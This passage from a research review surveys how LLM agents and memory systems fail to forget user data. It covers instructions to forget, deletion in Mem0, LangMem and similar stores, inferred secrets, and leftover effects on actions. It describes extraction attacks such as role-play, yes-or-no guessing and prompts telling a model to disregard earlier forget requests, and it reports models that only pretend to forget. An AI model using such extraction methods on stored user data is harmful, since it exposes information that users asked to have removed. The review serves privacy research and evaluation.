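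The AgentDojo result shows how relying on one question can mislead. Yao and colleagues explain the 0% by saying that the new task never called for the target. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with no forgetting had the same task and included the target in 97% of episodes. The instruction stopped the agent from volunteering the information, but not from giving it when a question called for it.

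Repeating a question reveals much less than changing it. On ToolSandbox, the researchers sampled five answers to the same task, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. The instructed agent leaked at least once in 70% of episodes, about the same as the 72% from a single answer. Testing an agent by asking one question many times could therefore give a developer false confidence.

The instruction also creates part of the problem, because it states the information to be forgotten. When someone asks the agent what it was told to forget, the agent can repeat the instruction. A vaguer request, such as "forget my address", would at least avoid adding another copy of that information.

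*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) offers some evidence about what happens inside a model that follows such an instruction. It trained models to withhold knowledge when a prompt told them to forget it. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and these models still arrived at the answer in the earlier layers. Only the last layer replaced it with a claim to have forgotten. The paper calls this pretending to forget. This finding fits the behaviour of the agents above, though those agents had no special training and the information was in their context.

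Yao and colleagues' percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary user would see a leak. Most of the tasks were written to call for the target, which pushes the figures up. But the researchers scored leaks by searching for the target's text, so they missed paraphrases and any case where the agent acted on the information without stating it, as in the provider experiment. They tried using a language model as a judge, which might have caught paraphrases, but dropped it because it reported leaks in 34% of the never-exposed control cases. The samples for the six questions were also small, so a true rate of 90% could still produce 30 leaks in 30 episodes.

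The biggest limitation is that these are small, old models. A stronger model might follow an instruction to forget more carefully.

### Tests on newer models

Ohrimenko tested two small OpenAI models with the whole conversation in their context and a standing instruction to remove anything the user asked them to. The conversations contained facts about 100 invented people, and the user asked the model to remove one fact about each person. Before the requests, both models answered every question about those facts correctly. Afterwards, gpt-4.1-nano still answered 96% correctly and gpt-5-nano 98.5%. Without the conversation, they answered 1% and 1.7% correctly.

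On a second set of facts, about fictional authors, gpt-5-nano scored 89% before the requests and 95% after them. Ohrimenko suggests that the score rose because the requests quoted the facts, which placed them closer to the questions. The instruction did not even appear to work in this experiment, probably because the questions asked for the facts directly.

Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, studied a related ability they call in-context forgetting, which is disregarding some of the text in the context while still using the rest. They tested advanced models on about 2,000 conversations. The models struggled when they had to disregard something, though they did well otherwise. Models that were better at remembering the conversation were not correspondingly better at disregarding parts of it, so we shouldn't expect better memory to solve this problem. The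 effect of a longer context varied with the situation.

ForgetBench, a public ranking by an anonymous team, scores leading commercial models on forgetting. According to ForgetBench's *The right to be forgotten* (2026), the team gave each model some information, told the model to forget it, and then tried to extract it with rephrased questions, role-play and indirect approaches. Ten models scored between 50 and 83 out of 100 for forgetting, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. The ranking isn't reliable, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has an overall score of 64.0 there but 90.6 in the team's own article.

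Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*. They wrote 50 long conversations containing 135 requests to forget something, and a control version of each conversation with small talk in place of the requests. In one part of the study, they put the whole conversation into the context of GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the models could forget only by following the request.

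| Result | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the fact when nobody had asked for it to be forgotten | 84.4% | 75.0% |
| Credited with forgetting the fact on request | 26.8% | 53.6% |
| Still answered questions about unrelated facts | 73.3% | 46.0% |
| Requests that passed every test | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Except when asked to replace an old fact with a new one, a model earned credit for forgetting only if it could answer the same question in the control version. The uncredited answers are therefore not all leaks. Failure to recall the fact in the first place could explain at most about a fifth of them for GPT-5.6 Luna, but up to half for DeepSeek.

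Some requests were harder than others. Both models did fairly well when the user replaced an old fact with a new one, giving the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value was still in the context, and Xie and colleagues could often extract it with role-play, yes-or-no guesses and other indirect questions.

DeepSeek scored better on forgetting, but it also failed to answer some questions about unrelated facts. In 66 of these 81 failures, it replied that it did not have the information, even though the facts were all still in its context. A user who asked this model to forget their address might find that it also said it did not have the date of their clinic visit.

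## What stored memory keeps after a record is deleted

Unlike a model reading one long conversation, a memory system can delete a record from persistent memory so that later sessions never receive it. But by the time a user asks for the deletion, the system may have used that record to write other records.

### How systems write memories from memories

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes the loop that most of these systems run. When new messages arrive, the software searches the store for related memories and gives them to a language model along with the messages. The model writes new memories, such as a fact about the user, a correction to an older fact or a summary of the session. The software saves each one with an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning, which it uses to find the text later. Future searches return these memories to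 the model's context when it writes more. In one run, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns.

Suppose the user gives their address on Monday. That evening the system saves the fact "Lives at 14 Alder Row" and a summary of the day. A week later it uses the summary to write a profile entry, "Prefers places near Harbour Street". Deleting Monday's message leaves the other three records in the store, and the profile entry came from the summary, so nothing links it directly to the message. (Copies can also remain in database files and backups.)

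A deleted record doesn't always leave a copy in later memories. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets and had a very small model write the memories. The model copied the exact secret into a later memory for 14 of them and the secret's topic for 22. A more capable model would probably copy more, since a good memory system is supposed to keep details.

The systems in the experiments below differ mainly in what they store. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a store and adds the results to the model's context.

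| What the system stores | Examples | What the address message might become |
|---|---|---|
| Messages as written | Naive RAG, Turn RAG | The same message |
| Messages and daily summaries | MemoryBank | The message and a line in Monday's summary |
| Extracted facts | Mem0 | "Lives at 14 Alder Row" |
| Linked notes | A-MEM | A note about the address, and changes to older notes about clinics |
| Merged summaries or narratives | LightMem, Nemori | Part of an account of the user's trip to the clinic |
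| Passages and a graph of facts | HippoRAG 2 | The passage and a link between the user and Alder Row |

A-MEM can rewrite existing notes when a new one arrives, so a note created before Monday may contain the address. Deleting everything the system created after the message would miss that note.

Developers have paid little attention to deletion. Ohrimenko found that the designers of existing long-term memory systems had not considered removing past messages. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, lists forgetting among the functions that developers implement least. Most systems that have it use decay, which lowers the ranking of old records so that searches return them less often, but the right query can still find them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every old version but leaves outdated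 ones out of ordinary searches. That is useful for auditing, but it does not satisfy a user who has asked for an address to be deleted.

### When a summary keeps a copy

AfterDeleteBench, the benchmark by Saleh and colleagues, tests the simplest way a deletion can fail, which is that a summary of the deleted record remains. For each of 200 invented user profiles, the researchers built one memory for the exposed agent and one for its control. The secret was a code. After the deletion, they put the remaining memory into the context of Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and asked the model for the code.

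After the record was deleted, the exposed agent still gave the exact code for 68% of profiles, and for 64% of a second set of 200 profiles with different names, codes and wording. The control never gave the code. Deletion worked every time when the memory held only individual records and no summary.

Both outcomes follow from the design. The "summary" was all the records joined word for word, so it always contained a full copy of the deleted message, and the researchers deliberately left that copy in place. The 68% therefore measures how often a small model repeats a code in its context, not how often real memory systems leave such a copy behind.

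The average also combines two very different results. In a quarter of the profiles, separate records held the parts of the code, and the agent never recovered the code. It recovered the code in 91% of the other profiles, or 85% in the second set.

The researchers also tried several strategies that allowed up to ten questions, but 3,081 of the 3,088 successes came on the first question. Rephrasing the question mattered much more in the experiments by Yao and colleagues, where the agent had been instructed to withhold the information. Here the agent had no reason to think the code was anything but an ordinary memory.

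### When only the pieces survive

Saleh and colleagues tested whether splitting a secret across records protects it, as the agent's failure with divided codes might suggest. Each code was made of a region, a word and a number. They stored the three parts as separate labelled records, gave a public rule for joining them, and checked that the complete code appeared nowhere in the model's context. The table shows the share of codes each model recovered in two sets of 104 profiles.

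| Model | Complete code survives | Only the three parts survive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 54% and 59% | 82% and 62% |
| Mistral | 100% and 72% | 99% and 86% |
| Phi-3 (Microsoft) | 96% and 97% | 92% and 92% |

The control recovered none. Storing the parts separately gave no consistent protection, and Qwen2.5 did better with the parts than with the whole code. This odd result probably means the layout of the memory affects how well a small model answers. This kind of derivational residue is easy to use, though, because the labels and the rule specify exactly what the model has to do.

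The researchers then left the number out of memory. No model recovered a complete code, but the models still gave the region in 66 to 100% of cases. A test that counted only complete codes would have scored this as perfect forgetting. Such a test would also pass an agent that revealed the street but not the full address.

### Writing the secret back

An agent that recovers a deleted secret may also save it again. Saleh and colleagues made copies of agents that had just recovered a code. They let some copies of each agent save the code to memory, prevented others from doing so, and then asked for the code in a new session.

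For Qwen2.5, writing the code back raised recall from 64 of 76 profiles to all 76, and from 58 to 69 of 75 in the second set. For Mistral, it made no difference in one set and a small difference in the other. For Phi-3, recall fell slightly. The effect was modest because the surviving summary already gave every agent a copy of the code. A new copy might matter more if someone later deleted the summary, because the new copy would remain.

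The researchers also tried a filter that blocks attempts to write the exact code to memory. It blocked all of them, but new sessions still produced the code for 68% and 64% of profiles. The filter cannot remove the summary, and it would let a paraphrase through.

### Replies that the scoring missed

The original AfterDeleteBench prompt required the model to put its answer in a field inside another field, but the scoring program looked for the answer one level up. Mistral and Phi-3 followed the prompt, so both scored zero, the same score they would have received if deletion had worked perfectly.

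In a later run, the researchers kept the full replies. The code appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's, but the program had scored every one as a failure to recover it. Once the prompt asked for the field that the program read, Mistral scored 72% and Phi-3 scored 75%.

The same mismatch reversed one comparison. Qwen2.5 included the code in all 76 replies in each condition, whether or not it wrote the code back to memory. With the old format, however, its measured recall fell from 72 to 55 of 76 when it wrote the code back, so saving a deleted secret seemed to make the agent less likely to reveal it. A developer who finds no leaks should therefore read some replies before concluding that the agent has forgotten anything.

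### Requests that never reach the store

In AfterDeleteBench, the researchers delete the record themselves. Normally, a user has to ask the agent to delete it, and the memory system has to recognize the request and act on it. BEMULA, the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, tests this with the same 50 conversations and 135 requests that they used for models with the whole conversation in context. Six memory systems each processed the conversations turn by turn, with the requests arriving as ordinary messages. The agent then answered each question in a new session, using only what the memory system retrieved.

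A request passes only if the agent no longer gives the fact when asked directly, resists five kinds of attempt to extract it, can still learn a new fact of the same kind (except when the request supplied a new value), and still answers three questions about unrelated facts. LangMem running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the best result, passing two of 135 requests (1.5%), while most systems passed none.

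This pass rate makes the systems look worse than they are. An average request involves more than ten questions of its own, and one wrong answer fails it. The agent must also answer the unrelated questions correctly in the control conversation, so a single fact that the system never stored fails every request in that conversation. The separate scores are more informative. These are for GPT-5.6 Luna:

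| System | What a request to forget can do | Recalled the fact in the control | Credited with forgetting | Kept unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Nothing, because the system stores it like any other message | 75.9% | 14.7% | 67.3% |
| Mem0 | Delete a fact, if the model updating the store decides to | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% |
| SimpleMem | Affect only the notes on the messages around it | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% |
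| LightMem | Nothing until a later offline update | 92.9% | 17.9% | 88.0% |
| A-MEM | Rewrite related notes, but not delete them | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% |
| LangMem | Delete notes that a search finds | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% |

Four of the six systems did worse at forgetting than the same model with the whole conversation in its context (26.8%). Naive RAG can even end up with an extra copy of the information, because it stores every message, including the request to forget. One request in the benchmark, for example, reads "Please forget that I had a routine physical examination in December 2024".

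Mem0's failure is more surprising, because Mem0 can delete facts. Its model compares each new message with similar stored facts and decides whether to add, change or delete something. Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, explains that contradictions trigger these deletions. "I've moved to 3 Quay Lane" contradicts a stored address, but "please forget my address" doesn't, so the request doesn't trigger a deletion.

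On the two stronger models, the memory systems also did fairly well when a user replaced one fact with another. The hardest requests were to forget a whole category, such as medical information, or everything from a certain month, because the system has to find many separate records.

The extraction attempts also help show how each system failed. When GPT-5.6 Luna had the whole conversation, it was most vulnerable to a prompt telling it to disregard earlier requests to forget, which makes sense because it forgot by following those requests. The same prompt worked least well against Mem0, and a plain indirect question worked best. Mem0's agent usually wasn't withholding anything, so the prompt had nothing to override.

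Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, found similar results with a separate set of 100 deletion requests. They asked about each fact before and after the request, and counted a success only if the agent had known the fact and then stopped revealing it. Mem0, HippoRAG 2 and a baseline that returned recent messages word for word never succeeded. Letta succeeded 19% of the time. When asked to forget something, its internal agent can edit a short core memory, but it cannot delete from the larger archive it searches.

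MilaMem, the researchers' own prototype, did best, with 47% of its deletions succeeding as judged by the agent's answers. When a user asks it to forget something, it can have a model choose the matching records from a list of likely ones, and it then hides those records from searches. It also keeps everything it receives in a separate log, which this kind of deletion doesn't change, so the text was still on the server even after a successful deletion.

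These figures are for deletion requests that users make in conversation. Neither group of researchers used Mem0's function for deleting a record by its identifier. A developer would avoid much of the problem by giving users a list of stored facts with a delete button beside each one, though each button would remove only that record.

Goel and colleagues also found that no system handled more than 3.7% of requests to correct a fact, which seems to conflict with the good results for replacement in BEMULA. The results differ because Goel and colleagues asked about facts that depended on the corrected one, and rejected any answer that gave both the old and new versions. After the user moves house, the equivalent question would be which clinic is nearest. A system can store the new address correctly and still answer "Harbour Street", because it stored the nearest clinic as a separate fact.

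### Systems that delete too much

LangMem was the only system in BEMULA that could remove records on request during a conversation. That feature is off by default, so Xie and colleagues switched it on. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem forgot more than any other memory system but kept only 20% of unrelated facts. In one case it deleted a street address that nobody had asked it to forget.

The requests did not cause all of that loss. In the control conversations, where nobody asked LangMem to forget anything, it recalled only half of the facts that the requests would have targeted. If it kept unrelated facts at the same rate, about 30 percentage points of the loss came from over-deletion and the rest from facts it had already failed to keep.

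With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same software recalled 92% of the target facts in the control conversations, received credit for forgetting 41%, and kept 74% of unrelated facts. So the model that decides what to delete matters at least as much as having a delete function. The size of the store also matters. LangMem can remove only the notes its search retrieves, and with GPT-5.6 Luna its forgetting score fell from 67% in the shortest conversations to 22% in the longest.

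Yang examined the choice of records more closely, using tests that send commands straight to the store, so the system doesn't have to recognize a request. The tests then check whether the unwanted text still appears in the top ten search results. Across 385 difficult cases and 13 configurations, the results depended on when a language model was involved.

- Systems that matched records without a language model almost always failed when an identifier appeared in another form, such as different spacing or another alphabet.
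- Systems in which a model wrote the memories recognized different spellings of an identifier, but they could not tell apart two identifiers that began the same way, such as "alice@x" and "alice.smith@x". They also could not remove one fact from a sentence and keep the other.
- Systems in which a model chose the records at the moment of deletion passed 92 to 93% of all cases. Each case took about 2.3 seconds, compared with less than 0.2 seconds without a model.

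These results have limitations. Yang developed one of the stores, and a language model drafted 253 of the cases, but adding a model at deletion time helped even more on the cases that people wrote. The larger limitation is that a case passes as soon as one search stops returning the text, so the test doesn't show whether other stored records would still reveal the secret.

### When the user's other records imply the secret

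MemCut, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, focuses on those other records. For each of its 456 secrets, the researchers marked the messages that state it (the disclosure) and the messages that help to imply it (the evidence). A sufficient set is a group of evidence messages that together imply the secret, all of which are needed to do so. A cut is a group of evidence messages that includes at least one from every sufficient set, so once it is removed, the remaining evidence no longer implies the secret.

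Write D for the disclosure and 𝒮 for the collection of all sufficient sets. Deleting a set of messages X forgets the secret when

D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮

The first condition requires the deletion to include every message that states the secret, and the second requires it to include a cut.

In one of their cases, the user asks the agent to forget that a firm their company hired, Arden Advisory, belongs to the wife of the company's finance chief. Seven other messages support the secret through four links:

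| Link | Messages that establish it |
|---|---|
| The company hired Arden | E1, a contract; E2, a note that Ravi, the finance chief, hired Arden |
| Nina Shah owns Arden | E3, a company filing; E4, a letter she signed as owner |
| Nina is married to Ravi | E5, plans for a dinner they are hosting; E6, a booking for their anniversary |
| Ravi is the finance chief | E2, the same note; E7, a staff list |

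Anyone who has a message covering each link can work out the secret. E2, E3 and E5 are enough, because E2 covers two links. The set of E1, E3, E5 and E7 is also enough. There are eight such sets in total.

Suppose the agent deletes four messages, E1, E3, E5 and E7. It has removed a message from every link, but E2, E4 and E6 are still enough to work out the secret. Deleting just two messages, E5 and E6, would have been a cut, because nothing else shows that Nina and Ravi are married.

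### What the agent can find and what the store still holds

Zhang and colleagues measure recovery in two ways. In native recovery, the agent answers a question about the secret using its own memory search. In residual recovery, the same model receives every surviving record that came from the evidence or the disclosure. The questions are multiple choice, with the option to decline, and an answer counts only if the model gets it right with the options in both orders.

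The researchers first deleted the disclosure and everything derived from it. They then added a guided cleanup, in which the software used the user's request to find 20 candidate messages and a language model chose ten more to delete. The ranges below cover four models.

| Memory design | Disclosure deleted: own search | Disclosure deleted: all evidence | After cleanup: own search | After cleanup: all evidence |
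|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn RAG (searches single messages) | 57–60% | 96–99% | 8–11% | 41–46% |
| Session RAG (searches whole sessions) | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
| Nemori | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
| LightMem | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

Before any deletion, Turn RAG's agent recovered 91 to 95% of secrets through its own search and 100% when given all the evidence, so a test using its own search would have been fairly accurate. After cleanup, the same test would miss about four in five of the secrets that could still be recovered from the store. The cleanup and the agent use the same search, so evidence that is hard to find with that search tends to survive the cleanup and stay out of the agent's answers. A better search tool, or a person reading the store, could still find that evidence.

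In the Arden case, for example, the software ranked messages by similarity to the user's request, and E1 and E3 were the only evidence messages in the first 20. Messages about an Arden Hotel and a different Nina ranked higher than most of the evidence. The model deleted both E1 and E3, but they belong to different links, so the secret survived. With 30 candidates, the model could have completed a cut by deleting E2, but it kept E2, presumably because a routine note about hiring a firm looked harmless. With 50 candidates, it deleted both E5 and E6, which finally broke a link.

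The limit of ten deletions was rarely the problem, since the smallest cut never exceeded five messages. On a subset of 144 secrets, deleting all 20 candidates instead of the chosen ten lowered recovery by at most 6.5 percentage points. Choosing the ten from 60 candidates instead of 20 lowered it by 12 to 24 points.

In the three systems that write their own summaries or notes, guided cleanup also deleted mostly unrelated messages. On average, only 3.6 of the ten deleted messages were evidence for the secret, and the system could still retain the secret afterward.

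Secrets like the Arden one, which connect several people or organizations, were the hardest to remove even though they needed the fewest deletions. The evidence for them contains the relevant names but few of the words in the request. Secrets that came from adding up figures were much easier to remove because more of the evidence resembled the request.

Clues to deleted facts can survive in images as well as text. The benchmark *MemLeak* also tested memories containing a user's images, and recovered 12% of deleted facts from the images that remained. Some of these images were stored under entirely different facts. Nearly half of the leaks from images could not be reproduced from the surviving text, so a cleanup that searched only text would have missed them.

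### Does an implied fact count as influence?

Measured against the never-exposed control, most of what remains in MemCut after deletion counts as leakage rather than influence. Zhang and colleagues placed most of the evidence earlier in the conversation than the disclosure, and only 1.8% of it in the same session.

Turn RAG makes this especially clear. It stores messages as written and derives nothing from them, and the researchers fixed the conversations in advance, so deleting the disclosure leaves essentially the same store that a never-exposed agent would have had. Its score of 96 to 99% is also the control's score. The disclosure had only made the secret easier to access, and deleting it removed that advantage, with recovery through the agent's own search falling from 91–95% to 57–60%.

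Deleting the evidence as well may remove documents the user needs. To hide who owns Arden, for example, the agent might have to delete the contract or the company filing. *Stashbird* (2026) describes a memory system whose behavior is consistent with the control. When a user deletes an episode, the system removes the facts that only that episode supported and keeps any that another episode still supports.

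Xie and colleagues are more permissive in BEMULA about requests to forget something the agent inferred but the user never stated, such as how long they have lived in their home. The agent may either delete the facts behind the inference or keep them and stop making the inference. This is sensible for a benchmark, but the second option is suppression and has all the weaknesses of an instruction to forget.

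A sensible default would be to remove the deleted message's influence and tell the user if other records still imply the secret, so the user can decide whether to keep the contract.

Some implied facts do count as influence, though. The control would never have saved the clinics' distances from the user's home, or rewritten an older A-MEM note after reading the address. A clue counts as influence if it would not exist without the deleted message. The text of the clue often doesn't show this, so the system needs a record of what each memory came from.

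### Which designs forget better

The clearest difference is between systems that turn a user's request into a deletion and systems that don't. In BEMULA, where LightMem had to act on requests by itself, it was credited with forgetting at most 18% of the time. In MemCut, where the researchers' software did the deleting, LightMem kept the fewest recoverable secrets of any design after cleanup. Similarly, Mem0 never forgot on request in the tests by Goel and colleagues, but it passed 68% of the difficult cases when Yang sent commands directly to the store. The tests differ in many other ways, so the exact gaps mean little, but both systems could clearly delete more than they did when users asked.

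MemCut doesn't show that systems that rewrite and summarize more forget less. LightMem rewrites the most of the five designs, but after cleanup its secrets were about as recoverable as those in Turn RAG, which rewrites nothing. MemoryBank, which summarizes only lightly, did worst. How much of the evidence each system's search could find explains these results better. Twenty candidates from MemoryBank contained an average of 3.0 evidence messages per secret, compared with 4.5 for the other two.

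That result depends on a record of which messages each summary came from, which most systems lack. The MemCut researchers kept one, so deleting a message also deleted every summary based on it. Without such a record, heavy rewriting leaves summaries that still contain the deleted text, a problem that AfterDeleteBench builds in on purpose. Keeping the record leads to over-deletion instead, because a summary of a whole day disappears when the user deletes one message from that day.

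The size of the unit a system searches also affects leakage and cleanup. Turn RAG and Session RAG store identical text, but Session RAG retrieves whole sessions. The Session RAG agent revealed fewer secrets after the disclosure was gone, but cleanup worked less well because most messages in a retrieved session had nothing to do with the secret.

A buyer can't judge how well a memory system forgets from how well it recalls. HippoRAG 2 scored highest on questions about very long histories among the systems Goel and colleagues tested, but it erased nothing when asked. MemPalace, which keeps everything as written and has no way to delete, failed all 385 of Yang's difficult cases.

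These comparisons come from invented conversations and mostly from one configuration of each system. The adapters connecting the systems to the tests also leave out some features. A different model can change the ranking, as LangMem's results show.

A store of unaltered messages is still the easiest design to reason about, because deleting a message leaves no summary of it behind. But if the store also contains the agent's replies, some of them are derived items. After the user deletes the message about Alder Row, the store would still hold the agent's reply that the Harbour Street clinic is five minutes from home.

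## Effects on behaviour, files and actions

Most of the experiments so far checked whether removed information appeared in what an agent wrote. An agent can also act on information without stating it. Its actions leave traces in files, calendars and other people's inboxes, and deleting text from the context does not remove them.

### A preference the agent kept acting on

The provider experiment by Yao and colleagues, described earlier, tested whether an agent kept acting on a preference its user had revoked. It compared several ways of forgetting, with 60 choices between the two providers for each (30 episodes, each run with the options in both orders).

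| What the researchers did | Agent avoided the provider | Agent stated the revoked reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Deleted the record in persistent memory | 100% | 0% |
| Told the agent to forget | 100% | 0% |
| Deleted matching text from the transcript and rebuilt the session | 100% | 0% |
| Removed the source text but kept derived items | 80% | 0% |
| Never exposed the agent to the preference | 32% | 0% |

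The control agent, which did not have the preference, avoided the provider in only 32% of choices. The preference reversed the agent's usual choice, and deleting the memory record did nothing to restore it.

The last column is the same for every method, including doing nothing, so a developer who searched the agents' answers for the revoked reason would have concluded that all of them had forgotten it. Reading the answers would not have helped much either, because choosing the other provider is an ordinary decision that the control also made about a third of the time. The developer could detect the influence only by comparing how often the exposed agent and the control make that choice.

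Rebuilding the session failed because the researchers removed text by matching it, and the model had reworded the preference in its notes. When they added the excluded provider's name to the list of text to delete, rebuilding reduced avoidance to 35%, about two choices in 60 away from the control. Avoidance stayed at 80% when they removed only the source text, because that method leaves the agent's own notes in place. Deleting by search can therefore work, but only if it covers every derived item and someone knows in advance which words to look for.

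That is realistic for an address but much less so for a preference. Suppose the user in the clinic session says they would rather not go to the clinic on Mill Lane, and the agent writes in its notes that Harbour Street suits them best. Deleting every mention of Mill Lane would leave that note unchanged.

The researchers also compared tool calls in their main set of 280 episodes, scoring how far each agent's choice of tool and its inputs differed from the control's, with zero meaning no difference. Agents that had forgotten nothing averaged 0.37. Agents told to forget averaged 0.39, as did agents rebuilt after matching text was deleted. Some of that difference may be damage from the removal itself, which the score can't separate from leftover influence. A text search would have missed the difference in the rebuilt agents' behaviour, because they never leaked the target's text.

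### Agents that copy their own past work

Besides preferences that users have stated, some agents learn from records of tasks they have finished, and a mistake in one record can affect many later tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Each record pairs a past task with what the agent did. When a new task arrives, the software finds the one to four records whose tasks are most similar and puts them in the context as examples.

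The agents started with 100 to 180 records in memory and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The researchers varied which finished tasks the software added to memory. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right with GPT-4o-mini.

| Finished tasks added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| All | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Those a language model judged successful | 31% | 37% | 61% |
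| Those that matched the known answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored every new memory than when they stored none. These figures come from the 2025 preprint. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) published a revised version. Ida's (2026) slides about that version, in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, give much larger differences for the network agent, which scored 72% with no additions to its memory, 60% with all additions and 85% with only correct ones.

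The researchers explain the results by what they call experience-following, meaning that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output. The correlation they report is weak evidence for this by itself, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers, and an agent that ignored its memory might produce the same pattern. In a more convincing experiment, they kept the driving agent's retrieved examples the same but replaced its past outputs with the correct ones. Performance improved at once under every policy for adding records, so the content of the old outputs was affecting the new ones. When they added errors to the driving agent's starting records, its performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks.

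Errors spread because the agent's output goes back into memory. Suppose an agent plans a walk and allows five minutes for 900 metres, which is far too short. The software stores the plan. A week later the agent plans a similar walk, finds the first plan among its examples and allows five minutes again. Memory now holds two bad records, so the next search is more likely to find one. In the driving experiment, the gap between agents with their own outputs and agents with corrected ones kept widening when the software stored everything, or when a language model decided what to store. The gap narrowed when the software stored only good outputs.

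Deleting the first bad plan would leave the second, which is a derived item. The experiments don't measure how much that matters, because the researchers didn't track whether a deleted record's errors survived in later ones. They did measure how routine deletion affects overall performance. The table below shows the results for agents that stored only correct outputs, with the number of records left at the end in brackets.

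| Records the software deleted | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Those it rarely retrieved | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Those that tended to precede poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Both groups | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Deleting the rarely retrieved records removed 60 to 83% of the store and changed accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. This is expected, because a record that no search returns can't influence anything. Deleting records that tended to precede poor results improved all three agents, although it removed fewer records. Many of those records came from tasks that looked similar to the new ones but needed a different output.

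So deleting a record that an agent uses changes what the agent does. In principle, this policy should also catch copies of a bad record, because tasks that rely on the copies will go badly too. But it needs a reliable judge of which tasks went badly. When a language model did the judging, the same policy lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

### When dropping old text works

There is also good evidence that removing text from the context can remove most of its effect. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 enter hotel receipts into Microsoft's Dynamics 365 accounting software. Each receipt has 4 to 23 lines, and the agent succeeds only if it allocates the total exactly. Every tool call returns a snapshot of the whole form, so a long session fills up with snapshots showing outdated balances.

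The researchers ran 50 receipts five times under each of three conditions. A second model answered any questions the agent asked.

| What the context kept | Receipts completed | 95% confidence interval | Tokens per 50 receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 65.1–76.3% | 1.48 million |
| Last five tool calls and their results | 79.0% | 73.5–83.6% | 0.54 million |
| Last five, plus a short summary of earlier calls | 91.6% | 87.5–94.4% | 0.55 million |

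The agent did better with less history. The improvement from adding a summary is clearer than the improvement from dropping old calls alone, which is uncertain because the first two intervals overlap and the results with five calls varied a lot between runs. The intervals are also too narrow, because they count five attempts at the same receipt as five different receipts. But dropping old calls also raised completion from 76.0% to 86.6% on travel receipts and from 75.6% to 89.4% on receipts for meals and gifts, so it probably does help.

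Lodha and colleagues think old snapshots do harm because the agent acts on form values that have since changed. They tested this by sorting the failed attempts by cause.

| Cause of failure | Full history | Last five calls | Last five plus summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on an outdated form state | 34 | 6 | 4 |
| Stopping too early | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Duplicating or skipping a repeated item | 12 | 11 | 5 |
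| Other | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Total | 73 | 53 | 21 |

The results match the researchers' predictions. Dropping old calls nearly eliminated errors from outdated values but made the agent lose track of its progress, and the summary fixed that. However, the results only partly support the explanation. An agent can hardly act on old snapshots that are no longer in its context, so errors from outdated values were almost bound to fall. The context also became much shorter, and long contexts lower accuracy even when nothing in them is out of date. The researchers didn't separate these two causes by replacing the old snapshots with irrelevant text of the same length, so outdated text remains a plausible but unproven cause.

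The almost guaranteed result is still useful because it shows that the old balances were affecting what the agent did, and that they mostly stopped doing so after they were removed. But the conditions were favourable. The software removed each of the agent's requests together with its result, which left fewer derived items behind, and every new tool call supplied the correct balance. Models and memory systems also did best at forgetting when a user replaced an old fact with a new one, but people who want their address forgotten usually don't provide a new one.

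Dropping the calls from the context also didn't remove the expense lines the agent had entered in Dynamics 365. Without a record of those entries, an agent may enter the same line again. Failures from duplicated or skipped items hardly changed until the summary restored a record of what the agent had done.

### Deleting an output before or after the agent reads it

Programming agents do most of their work in files, so they are a good case for studying what happens after text is removed from the context. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (October 2026), Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues ran two such agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, on 100 real software bugs, both with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They deleted varying amounts of the agents' written reasoning, their tool outputs or both, in 42 configurations and 9,400 runs.

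The configurations also differed in when the software deleted material. In half of them, it waited until two turns after the material appeared, so the agent had a chance to use it. (A turn is one model call along with its tool calls and their results.) In the other half, it deleted the material before the next model call, so the agent never read the deleted tool outputs. The table shows how many bugs out of 100 each agent fixed when the software deleted whole items.

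| What the software deleted | Mini-SWE-agent, two turns later | Mini-SWE-agent, at once | Trae agent, two turns later | Trae agent, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasoning | 74 | 75 | 72 | 77 |
| Half of the tool outputs | 73 | 72 | 72 | 73 |
| Three quarters of the tool outputs | 70 | 56 | 70 | 66 |
| All tool outputs | 69 | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| Everything, including the tool calls | 59 | 2 | 43 | 0 |

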